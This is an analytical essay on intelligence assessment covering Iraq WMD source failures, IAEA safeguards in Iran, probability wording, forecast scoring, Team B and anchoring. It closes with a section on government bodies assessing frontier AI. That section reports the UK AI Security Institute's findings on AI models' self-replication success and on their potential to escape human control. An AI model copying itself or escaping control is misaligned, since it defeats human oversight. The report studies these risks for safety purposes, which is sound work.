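But the mistake about the mobile factories began long before the deadline. Curveball's reports had already led the agencies to raise their assessment of Iraq's biological programme in an estimate of December 2000, when they had no war vote to prepare for. They had nearly two years to check him before the October estimate, but did not. They had another four months before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

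The deadline made the drafters less likely to find the problem, but the agencies had failed to check the sources even when they were not in a hurry. More time would therefore have helped only if somebody had used it to check them.

### What the Butler Review found about British sources

Lord Butler's inquiry, which reported in July 2004, found similar problems in Britain. When MI6, the foreign intelligence service, rechecked its Iraqi sources after the war, it found reasons to doubt a high proportion of them. When reporting on subjects they did not know well, some had passed on what other people told them. The inquiry also found that MI6 had weakened its checks on the quality of reports. It recommended that these checks get enough resources and that the officers doing them have the standing to challenge a report.

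In one British case, the reverse of Curveball, the people best able to judge a report never saw it. In September 2002 MI6 received a report from a new source that Iraq had stepped up production of chemical and biological agents. Experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff, the Ministry of Defence's analysts, had doubts about the wording of the government's public dossier on Iraqi weapons, and the report seemed to answer them. MI6 considered the report too sensitive to show to these experts, so their superiors overruled them using evidence they could not examine. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer considered the source reliable. Butler concluded that the experts should have seen it.

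Agencies usually restrict a report to protect the source's life or position, which can be a good reason. But drafters can learn about a source's reliability without learning the source's name. They need to know whether the source saw the events firsthand, how long the source has been reporting, who has questioned the source, and whether seemingly independent reports come from someone else. If the collecting agency later loses confidence in a source, it should tell everyone who received the source's reports and identify the estimates that used them. Experts should not have to drop an objection because of a report they cannot see.

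### Assumptions that survive better access

The Silberman-Robb commission had far more access than the analysts it was judging. Silberman had promised to resign if the government refused any request for information, and later invoked that promise, according to AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers. The commissioners also knew from the start that the weapons had not been found, which made it much easier to recognise which reports were bad.

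The WMD Commission found that the agencies had collected very little useful intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes, and had also not told policymakers how far their judgements rested on assumptions. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than the agencies had believed. Analysts therefore tended to explain the lack of evidence in 2002 as successful concealment, much as the Air Force had done with Soviet missiles in 1961.

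More collection could strengthen a mistaken belief. Analysts thought that activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in Iraq had increased. According to the WMD Commission, they did not realise that they might just have been looking at more satellite photographs. For example, if trucks visit a site on one day in five, ten photographs taken on different days will show trucks about twice, and 50 will show them about ten times, even though the trucks come no more often. To avoid this error, analysts need to know how often the satellites took pictures, so that they can compare the share of photographs that show trucks.

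Photographs also did little to help analysts predict what a government would decide next. During the 1960s, satellites allowed them to count existing Soviet launchers more and more accurately. But the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* found that their forecasts in that decade had underestimated the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed the American missile force. In the 1962 Cuban estimate, analysts had also misjudged what Soviet leaders would risk.

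The photographs had some effect on the Air Force, which lowered its estimate by more than half in September 1961. But its new figure of about 50 launchers was still twice the top of the range the other agencies accepted, because the Air Force still assumed that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM in substantial numbers. Assessors who believe an adversary is hiding something should therefore decide in advance how much unsuccessful searching would change their minds.

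## Inspectors who depend on the inspected party

Intelligence agencies mostly collect information without the target's permission, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depends on governments to tell it what nuclear material they have, and its inspectors can check only where a government lets them in. This access lets inspectors weigh and sample uranium that no satellite could measure. But a government can withdraw it, as Iran has done in stages since 2021.

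### Declarations and routine checks

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each government declares its nuclear material and where it is held, and the IAEA checks that none of the material has gone into weapons. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a 4 June report by Director General Rafael Grossi, Iran's agreement requires it to provide accounts of its material, design information for each site, and access to verify both.

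Inspectors check these accounts by starting from the last quantity they verified, adding what the plant has produced or received, subtracting what it has used or shipped, and comparing the result with what they find. On routine inspections they count and weigh containers, take samples and read the plant's operating records.

Between visits, IAEA cameras record activity in the plant, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge." Its guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

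### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors cannot find a plant by checking accounts that omit it. In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites but missed its bomb programme. The IAEA's members therefore drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that governments can choose to sign. Those that do must declare more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit other places at short notice, which the IAEA calls complementary access.

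Even with the protocol, inspectors may have to negotiate access. Iran was applying it provisionally when the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared places in January 2020. Iran did not agree until late August. Inspectors then took environmental samples at one and scheduled a visit to the other, according to the International Crisis Group.

The basic safeguards agreement also lets the IAEA request a special inspection if it considers a government's information inadequate. The agency has rarely used this power, and inspectors still need the government's consent to enter. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors reported it to the UN Security Council, but the inspection never took place.

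### Annual, quarterly and extra reports

Every year the IAEA reports what it could conclude about each country in the previous year. It says its report for 2024 covered 190 countries, and that its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 places that year.

How much the IAEA can conclude about a country depends on the access that country gives it. For 75 countries with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61 with a protocol, it could conclude only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. It draws no conclusion for countries that keep an outdated agreement for small quantities of material, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* noted with concern.

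The report for 2025, which the Board discussed in June 2026, contained no conclusion about the material, including the highly enriched uranium, at several Iranian facilities. The full report is confidential. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asked the Board to publish the statement of conclusions and its background.

The Board also asks for more frequent reports on particular countries. In November 2025 it told Grossi to report on Iran before each regular quarterly meeting, including the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of its uranium. These reports also go to the Security Council. They can follow inspections very closely. The one dated 4 June 2026 covers an inspection that ended on 3 June, and the Board made it public six days later.

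Grossi also reports when something changes. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, he informed the Board and the Security Council. The Board can also request extra reports. In November 2024 it asked for a full assessment of Iran's possible undeclared nuclear material, and Grossi delivered the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) on 31 May 2025.

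Twelve days later the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report such a breach to the Security Council but sets no deadline, a weakness it shares with the 2022 US law on Iran. A joint statement by four Western governments, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists five meetings at which the Board held off on reporting to give Iran more time. On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding the breach, the Board voted to report it. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

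### How Iran reduced monitoring before the strikes

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, while the United States was still enforcing the sanctions it had reimposed after leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, which requires governments to send the IAEA design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

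Iran also shut inspectors out of the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. IAEA cameras kept recording there for a time, but Iran held the recordings and promised to release them only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022, when the Board criticised Iran over the uranium traces, Iran had 27 cameras removed and left about 40 in place. Grossi warned that if the removed cameras stayed off for three or four weeks, the IAEA would probably be unable to restore continuity of knowledge. Iran later let the IAEA reinstall some cameras but did not hand over the recordings.

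The IAEA still had good information about the uranium. Its inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times. They could measure what the enrichment plants produced, although they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had.

That June, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If Iran had followed modified Code 3.1, the IAEA would have received the design while the plant was still being planned.

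### From the strikes to the latest report

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming work, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board ordered the new quarterly reports. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped for a second time.

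The quarterly reports show how little inspectors have seen since:

| Report | Where inspectors had been |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Several undamaged sites, but no bombed ones |
| February 2026 | Every undamaged facility at least once since June 2025, except an unfinished power plant |
| June 2026 | Only the Bushehr power plant since the second round of attacks began |
| September 2026 | Nowhere since the June report |
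| November 2026 | Only Bushehr since the September report |

The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. For one bomb, the IAEA uses a threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is the amount in about 42 kg of the 60 per cent material. Iran's stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough by that measure for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

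In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. In the latest report, of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". He was not accusing Iran of diverting any. Commercial satellite images have shown the IAEA vehicles at a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the IAEA cannot tell from the images what the vehicles carried.

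### Why later inspections cannot fully repair a gap

Inspectors who return after a long absence can measure what is there, but they also need to know what happened while they were away to establish that nothing is missing.

If inspectors entered the Isfahan tunnels and found 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, for example, they would be about 41 kg short, which is nearly enough for one bomb. The missing material could be under rubble at another bombed site or in a secret store, or it could have leaked from broken cylinders. Inspectors could dig and take samples, but they might never recover enough to rule out a secret store. Even the 8 kg they had not verified before the attacks would add to the doubt.

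Even if inspectors found all 440.9 kg, they would still have to account for about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, because Iran could have enriched some of it further. Accounting for it would be easier if most of the cylinders were intact and still had their original seals.

Centrifuges are harder to account for. Inspectors could count the machines Iran shows them, but not any it had built since 2021 and put elsewhere. They could compare production records with purchases of materials and question the staff, but most of this evidence would come from Iran. The missing camera recordings would help only if inspectors could establish that nobody had altered or deleted any.

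A cooperative government can narrow such a gap. After South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, inspectors used years of operating records to reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium the country had made, and found no reason to think its declaration was incomplete. But South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted to convince the inspectors that it had.

Inspectors could establish a new baseline in Iran and monitor reliably from then on, but their confidence about what happened during the gap in monitoring would still depend partly on Iran's account. Keeping cameras running during a dispute is therefore much easier than reconstructing the record afterwards.

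### Lost access as a finding in itself

The IAEA reports a loss of access even when it has no new information about the uranium. Without such reports, readers would probably assume that the last measurement still held, and some assume so anyway. The Associated Press wrote in both February and November 2026 that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 972 pounds (440.9 kg), as though the IAEA had checked recently. By 13 November the figure was 17 months old, although inspectors should check this material every month.

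Critics say that the reports inflame the dispute. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the Board's finding of June 2025 seemed to mark the start of a serious escalation. Israel attacked the day after that finding, and the second round of attacks began the day after the report of 27 February 2026. A large air campaign takes more than a day to plan, so neither document can have prompted the planning. The June finding was also about old uranium traces, not lost access. But the documents may have made the attacks easier to justify.

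Criticizing a state can also lead it to restrict inspectors' access. Iran removed the cameras in 2022 and ended the Cairo agreement in 2025 as the Board passed resolutions against the country. But Iran was responding to votes by governments, which the inspectors could not have avoided without hiding what they knew.

Readers can also take a refusal as stronger evidence of cheating than it is. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a government has moved uranium to a secret store. In peacetime, it might refuse inspectors 90 per cent of the time if it had moved the uranium and 10 per cent of the time if it had not. A refusal would then raise the chance from 20 to 69 per cent.

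After two bombing campaigns, an honest government also has reason to fear that information about its sites will help an enemy choose targets. If an honest government would refuse 80 per cent of the time and a cheating one 95 per cent, a refusal would raise the chance that the government is cheating only from 20 to 23 per cent. Readers would learn little from the refusal about where the uranium was, but they would still need to know that inspectors could no longer rule out a secret store.

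A report should therefore say why access ended. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2026 that the attacks had caused the loss of continuity and that the IAEA was assigning responsibility "to the victim rather than to the aggressors", according to the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The attacks did break the uranium record, as he says. But Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors four years earlier, and it has not supplied the written account of its material that its safeguards agreement requires after an attack.

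The IAEA already makes this distinction for Ukraine, where the war keeps inspectors from reaching some of the declared nuclear material. According to the European Union, the agency withheld its broadest conclusion in its annual report for 2025 for reasons outside Ukraine's control, and reported that inspectors had found no sign of a proliferation concern.

The opposite complaint is that the reports on Iran contain too little. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington think tank, objected that the June report gave much less detail about the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews. The report also left out other places where the uranium might be. The IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times. A report could include such a belief next to the list of things inspectors cannot verify, clearly labeled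 as an estimate and with the date of the evidence. The IAEA would have to keep exact locations confidential, since they could help someone plan another strike.

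## Stating uncertainty and checking accuracy

When assessors cannot verify something, such as where Iran keeps its uranium, officials still need to know how likely each possibility is. Assessors usually express this in words rather than numbers, and their readers may interpret those words very differently. Vague words also make it hard to check later whether a judgement was right.

### What "serious possibility" meant

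In March 1951 the Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

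Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave each of five phrases a range of probabilities. "Almost certain", for example, meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. Some people at the office, whom Kent called the poets, thought such definitions gave language a false precision. Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a shared vocabulary.

A CIA survey of analysts and policy officials later found much closer agreement on the meaning of some phrases than others. For "highly likely", about 80 per cent of each group gave a probability within ten percentage points of the most common answer. For "serious possibility", only 49 per cent of the analysts and 55 per cent of the officials did.

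Such misunderstandings can affect major decisions. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this as encouragement.

### The American and British scales

The US agencies now use the scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

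| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

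The US ranges touch, while the British ones have gaps between them so that analysts do not have to argue over whether a judgement falls just above or just below a boundary. The two scales can also give the same probability different labels. A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so allies who share assessments should share the numbers too.

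Printing the numbers would avoid this problem. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA history of the experiment. The British government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent could make them look too precise.

*Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments* (Levin, 2025) argues that when analysts have little data about a one-off decision, they are really judging how well their reasoning holds together, and should map out the argument instead of estimating a probability. An argument map would help reviewers find a weak step, but officials still need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on precautions.

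### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and confidence is how well founded that judgement is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a general's plans might also put the chance of a coup at 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because one good source could move the estimate to 10 or 90 per cent.

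British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the quality of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from. The US directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

According to the National Intelligence University, several intelligence estimates, including the 2002 estimate on Iraq, used confidence levels without explaining them. The Iraq estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, but readers could not tell how much that judgment depended on the unchecked story of the source Curveball. A confidence statement is most useful when it identifies the source or assumption that would most weaken the judgment if it were wrong.

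### Scoring a forecast

Reviewers can measure both calibration and discrimination in a set of forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. If 40 per cent of the events in a set happen, someone who says "40 per cent" every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because the forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

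The Brier score combines both skills. For a single forecast it is

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an analyst gives an 80 per cent chance of a missile test and a 30 per cent chance of a coup, and both happen. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.265. Answering 50 per cent both times would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, since an event with a 30 per cent chance should happen fairly often.

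### The Canadian record

The best public evidence on the accuracy of a working intelligence office comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts but not in the finished reports.

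The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts whose outcome was unclear and forecasts that had no numerical probability, mostly because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". They also dropped a few for other reasons, which left 1,514. Two experts from outside the division coded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded.

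In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always gave the overall frequency of events. The score breaks down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

where 0.182 is the improvement from discrimination and 0.016 is the penalty for poor calibration. Senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones.

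Most of the calibration error came from too much caution. The analysts set probabilities too low for events they considered likely and too high for those they considered unlikely. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts may hedge because they have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials.

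They also found that moving the forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent would have cut the average calibration error from about 13 percentage points to about 5. But their adjustment would turn a 90 per cent forecast into a certainty, and an official who is told something is certain has no reason to prepare for the alternative. An assessment body that adopted this kind of correction should not move any forecast all the way to 0 or 100 per cent.

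The exclusions make little difference to the result. When Mandel and Barnes gave the unclear outcomes partial or even odds, the score rose only to 0.090, and counting the unnumbered forecasts as 50 per cent gave 0.097. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2018) extracted 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. The analysts again did very well but were too cautious. They were as accurate in key judgements as in the rest, which counts against the idea that easy questions explain the result.

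These scores still leave out events that the analysts never thought to forecast, so an office could score very well for ten years and miss an invasion. The Canadians also chose what to forecast, so nobody can compare their scores directly with those of an office that answered different questions.

### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared forecasts in US intelligence reports with forecasts on the same questions from a prediction market of people inside the intelligence agencies. Most of the reports gave no usable probabilities, so five analysts who had not written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. Stastny and Lehner found the market significantly more accurate and suggested that combining many people's forecasts might explain its advantage.

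Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data and thought it was too soon to tell whether the market was more accurate than the reports. The five readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's before they read the reports, and slightly more accurate afterwards. Mandel also found that the probabilities the readers attributed to the reports closely followed their own opinions, so the study may have measured the readers' views as much as the reports' accuracy.

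Mandel's objection is convincing, and it also supports printing probabilities, since nobody would then have to guess what a report meant. The agencies have not run such a test, so the study does not show that a market should replace written analysis. An official also can't learn from a market price why an event is likely or what would change the odds.

Evidence about which people and methods forecast well comes mostly from a government-sponsored tournament in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that some people were consistently better than others. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information helped, and people who frequently updated their forecasts tended to do better.

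### Reviewing past judgements

Assessment bodies began checking their own records long before these studies. In 1951, staff of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions written since 1947. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, reports that they classed 25 as correct, 3 as wrong and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect". All three mistakes concerned China. By that count, the committee was right in 69 per cent of all the assessments, or 89 per cent of the 28 classed as correct or wrong.

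Both figures make the committee's record look better than it was. The reviewers acknowledged that the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion. They also admitted that it had sometimes written "somewhat equivocally", which left it a wide margin of error.

The Office of National Estimates started similar "validity studies" in 1955. Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, tried to calculate what share of the estimates had been right and concluded that it was impossible. Some forecasts had no deadline, and others concerned decisions by foreign governments that never became known. Officials can also act on a warning and prevent the event, which makes a good forecast look wrong.

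The first two problems are partly avoidable. If the drafters write a few forecasts with a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome, a later reviewer can score them in minutes. The drafters should also record what officials did in response. The rest of the estimate can stay in ordinary prose, since many important judgements explain events or describe a government's motives and do not fit this format.

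The US agencies review their reports regularly, but mostly for method. Each year ODNI's reviewers grade a random sample against the directive's standards on a scale from 0 to 3. Two people grade each report separately, then agree on a score, which a third checks. Riehle notes that they grade every standard except accuracy, because it is hard to determine. They have, however, measured accuracy on request. A report on naval intelligence, declassified in 2016, found that about 56 per cent of the Navy's products were accurate, compared with 87 per cent of judgements about the future across all the agencies. But the reviewers classed 45 per cent of all the judgements as unclear.

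Grading a report's method may not be an adequate substitute for checking its accuracy. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, graded 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces against seven of the nine American standards. Reports whose predictions came true tended to have higher grades than reports whose predictions failed or gave even odds, but the grades were only weakly related to the accuracy of the stated probabilities. The raters graded method before looking up the outcomes, but the reports covered real events, so the raters may already have known some of the results. The trainees worked only from open sources, and results might differ for experienced analysts.

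Outsiders can rarely do this checking in time to help. *Evaluating the quality of intelligence analysis* (Lathouwers, 2025) examined American estimates of the Arab-Israeli conflict that were between 51 and 78 years old. A standing body can review last year's edition while its authors still remember why they reached their conclusions.

### Listing gaps and changes

Another useful check is a list of what the assessors do not know. The US directive instructs analysts to identify critical information gaps and work with collectors to fill them, and British standards call for separating judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. A standing body can carry its list from one edition to the next. If the same gap appears in three editions, readers can ask whether anyone has tried to fill it.

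The US directive also tells analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones. A simple way to do this is with a table, like the one below for an imaginary country's missile programme.

| Judgement | Last edition | This edition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range test within a year | 30% | 55% | Two engine tests since May |
| Number of launchers | 20–30 | 35–50 | Better satellite coverage, no sign of new construction |
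| Sale of missiles abroad within a year | 10% | 10% | Re-examined in March, no new evidence |
| Stock of fuel | 10–15 tonnes | No estimate | Inspectors lost access in June |

Without the last column, readers would probably think that the country had built more launchers since the last edition, when the assessors had only found ones they had missed. The third row would not appear under the American rules. ODNI says recurring products "need not confirm consistency with previous editions" if nothing has changed. Leaving out the row saves space, but readers cannot tell whether analysts have tested a judgement again or just copied it.

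### Team B

An outside group can also write a rival assessment from the same evidence, which is called competitive analysis. The best-known case began in 1974, when Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, showed that US forecasts during the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile numbers. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that outsiders challenge the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Colby, then the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted because he doubted that a temporary group could do better. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the experiment in 1976.

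The CIA gave three outside panels access to the secret evidence. One studied Soviet missile accuracy, another studied defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third studied Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third panel, which is the one people usually mean by Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

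Pipes and his colleagues argued that the agencies had counted Soviet weapons carefully but misunderstood their purpose. American officials saw nuclear weapons mainly as a way to deter war, and analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B inferred from Soviet military writings and Russian history that Moscow wanted superiority and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. When the two sides met in November, Team B's experienced outsiders overwhelmed the CIA's mostly younger analysts. The agencies' own estimate that December was gloomier than earlier editions, although participants disagreed about how much of the change came from Team B. Accounts of the exercise were already reaching the press.

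Many of Team B's specific claims turned out to be wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might already have deployed a system that could. The Air Force had treated missing evidence similarly during the missile gap. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, later concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate had been wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger.

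Pipes defended the exercise in a 1986 article for the magazine *Commentary*. He said that his panel's task had been to judge Soviet aims, so critics who counted bombers had missed the point. His defense had some merit, because assuming that an adversary thinks like an American is a real error, and one that had also contributed to the Cuban estimate. Warsaw Pact plans that became public after the Cold War also provided for large-scale nuclear strikes in Europe. But a country can prepare to fight a nuclear war without expecting to win it, and former Soviet officers told American researchers in the 1990s that their leaders had understood how catastrophic such a war would be and wanted to avoid it.

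The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the episode in 1978. It accepted some of Team B's criticisms of the estimates but found that the panel represented only part of the range of informed opinion. This was the main flaw in the design, because a single rival team was likely to push the drafters, if at all, in the direction the organisers had chosen. The agencies' estimates from 1974 to 1986 generally projected that Soviet forces would modernise faster than they did, so a challenge from the opposite side would have been useful in 1976.

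A fairer test would have used a second outside team that thought the agencies were too pessimistic. All three groups would have given probabilities for the same events and set a date for scoring them. The results could have shown which group judged the evidence best, though questions about Soviet aims would still have been hard to settle.

Team B also disbanded once it had reported, so it never had to revisit its forecasts. Dutch military intelligence, by contrast, has a permanent office for challenging its analysts. Claver writes in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* that the office at first carried out dozens of reviews a year, using contrarian analyses and competing hypotheses. The staff of a permanent office can see whether their objections proved right, but over time they may come to share their colleagues' assumptions.

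### Whether new editions stay too close to old ones

Psychologists have shown in many experiments that people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. The drafters of a recurring assessment start with last year's text, so they seem especially likely to do this. But no published study appears to have measured anchoring across successive editions of an intelligence assessment. The evidence consists of experiments on other tasks and a few historical cases.

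The annual estimates of Soviet forces erred in the same direction for years at a time. Drafters forecast too few missiles through much of the 1960s, and for more than a decade from 1974 they forecast modernisation that was too fast. Anchoring on earlier estimates could explain both runs of errors, but so could evidence that always arrived late, or a mistaken assumption that drafters reconsidered each year and still believed. Historians tend to study failures, so nobody knows how often drafters revised a judgement promptly and got it right.

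A series of revisions in the same direction is a better sign of anchoring than a small change between editions, which often means only that little has happened. If drafters use all their evidence each time, they should be about as likely to raise an estimated quantity next year as to lower it. Five revisions in a row would then all go the same way about one time in 16. A body that tracks 20 quantities should expect this in one or two of them by chance, so it should look into such a run without assuming that something is wrong.

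This test does not work for the probability of a rare event before a deadline. If an invasion has a small chance of happening this year, analysts should lower the probability slightly in most quiet months and occasionally raise it sharply, so several small reductions in a row would be normal.

A more direct test is to have two analysts write an estimate from the evidence without seeing the last edition, then compare it with the usual team's draft. This would take too much time for every judgement, but a body could do it for one or two important ones in each edition. The US directive warns analysts against being "unduly constrained by previous judgments" when new developments call for a change. A fresh estimate could also catch a judgement that was wrong from the start, even if nothing new has happened since.

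## Government bodies that assess frontier AI in 2026

Few of the bodies that assess frontier AI have published several comparable reports. Without these, reviewers cannot check a body's record or notice that it has failed to update an old judgement. The British institute, one of the oldest, dates from 2023, and the United States has reorganised its arrangements several times since then. The bodies also differ in what they may assess, how often they report, what prompts an extra report, how much staff and money they have, and who reads the results.

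### The UK AI Security Institute

The Institute informs governments about the risks of advanced AI by measuring how well models can hack computers, help with chemistry and biology, and work for long periods without human help. It also studies whether models could escape human control and how AI affects society. It has more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is about $80 million a year, judging by ABC News' comparison with its American counterpart.

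The UK AI Security Institute's recurring assessment is the Frontier AI Trends Report. The first edition came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. In the Institute's tests, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of experience, in early 2024 and half by late 2025. In simplified tests of self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

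The Institute also measured how much models help non-experts write laboratory instructions for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. People who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with a model would be about 54 per cent, or between 41 and 66 per cent across the confidence interval.

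The report is less useful to officials worried about a particular model, because the Institute aimed to show trends rather than compare models or companies. The Institute withheld details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, and warned that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

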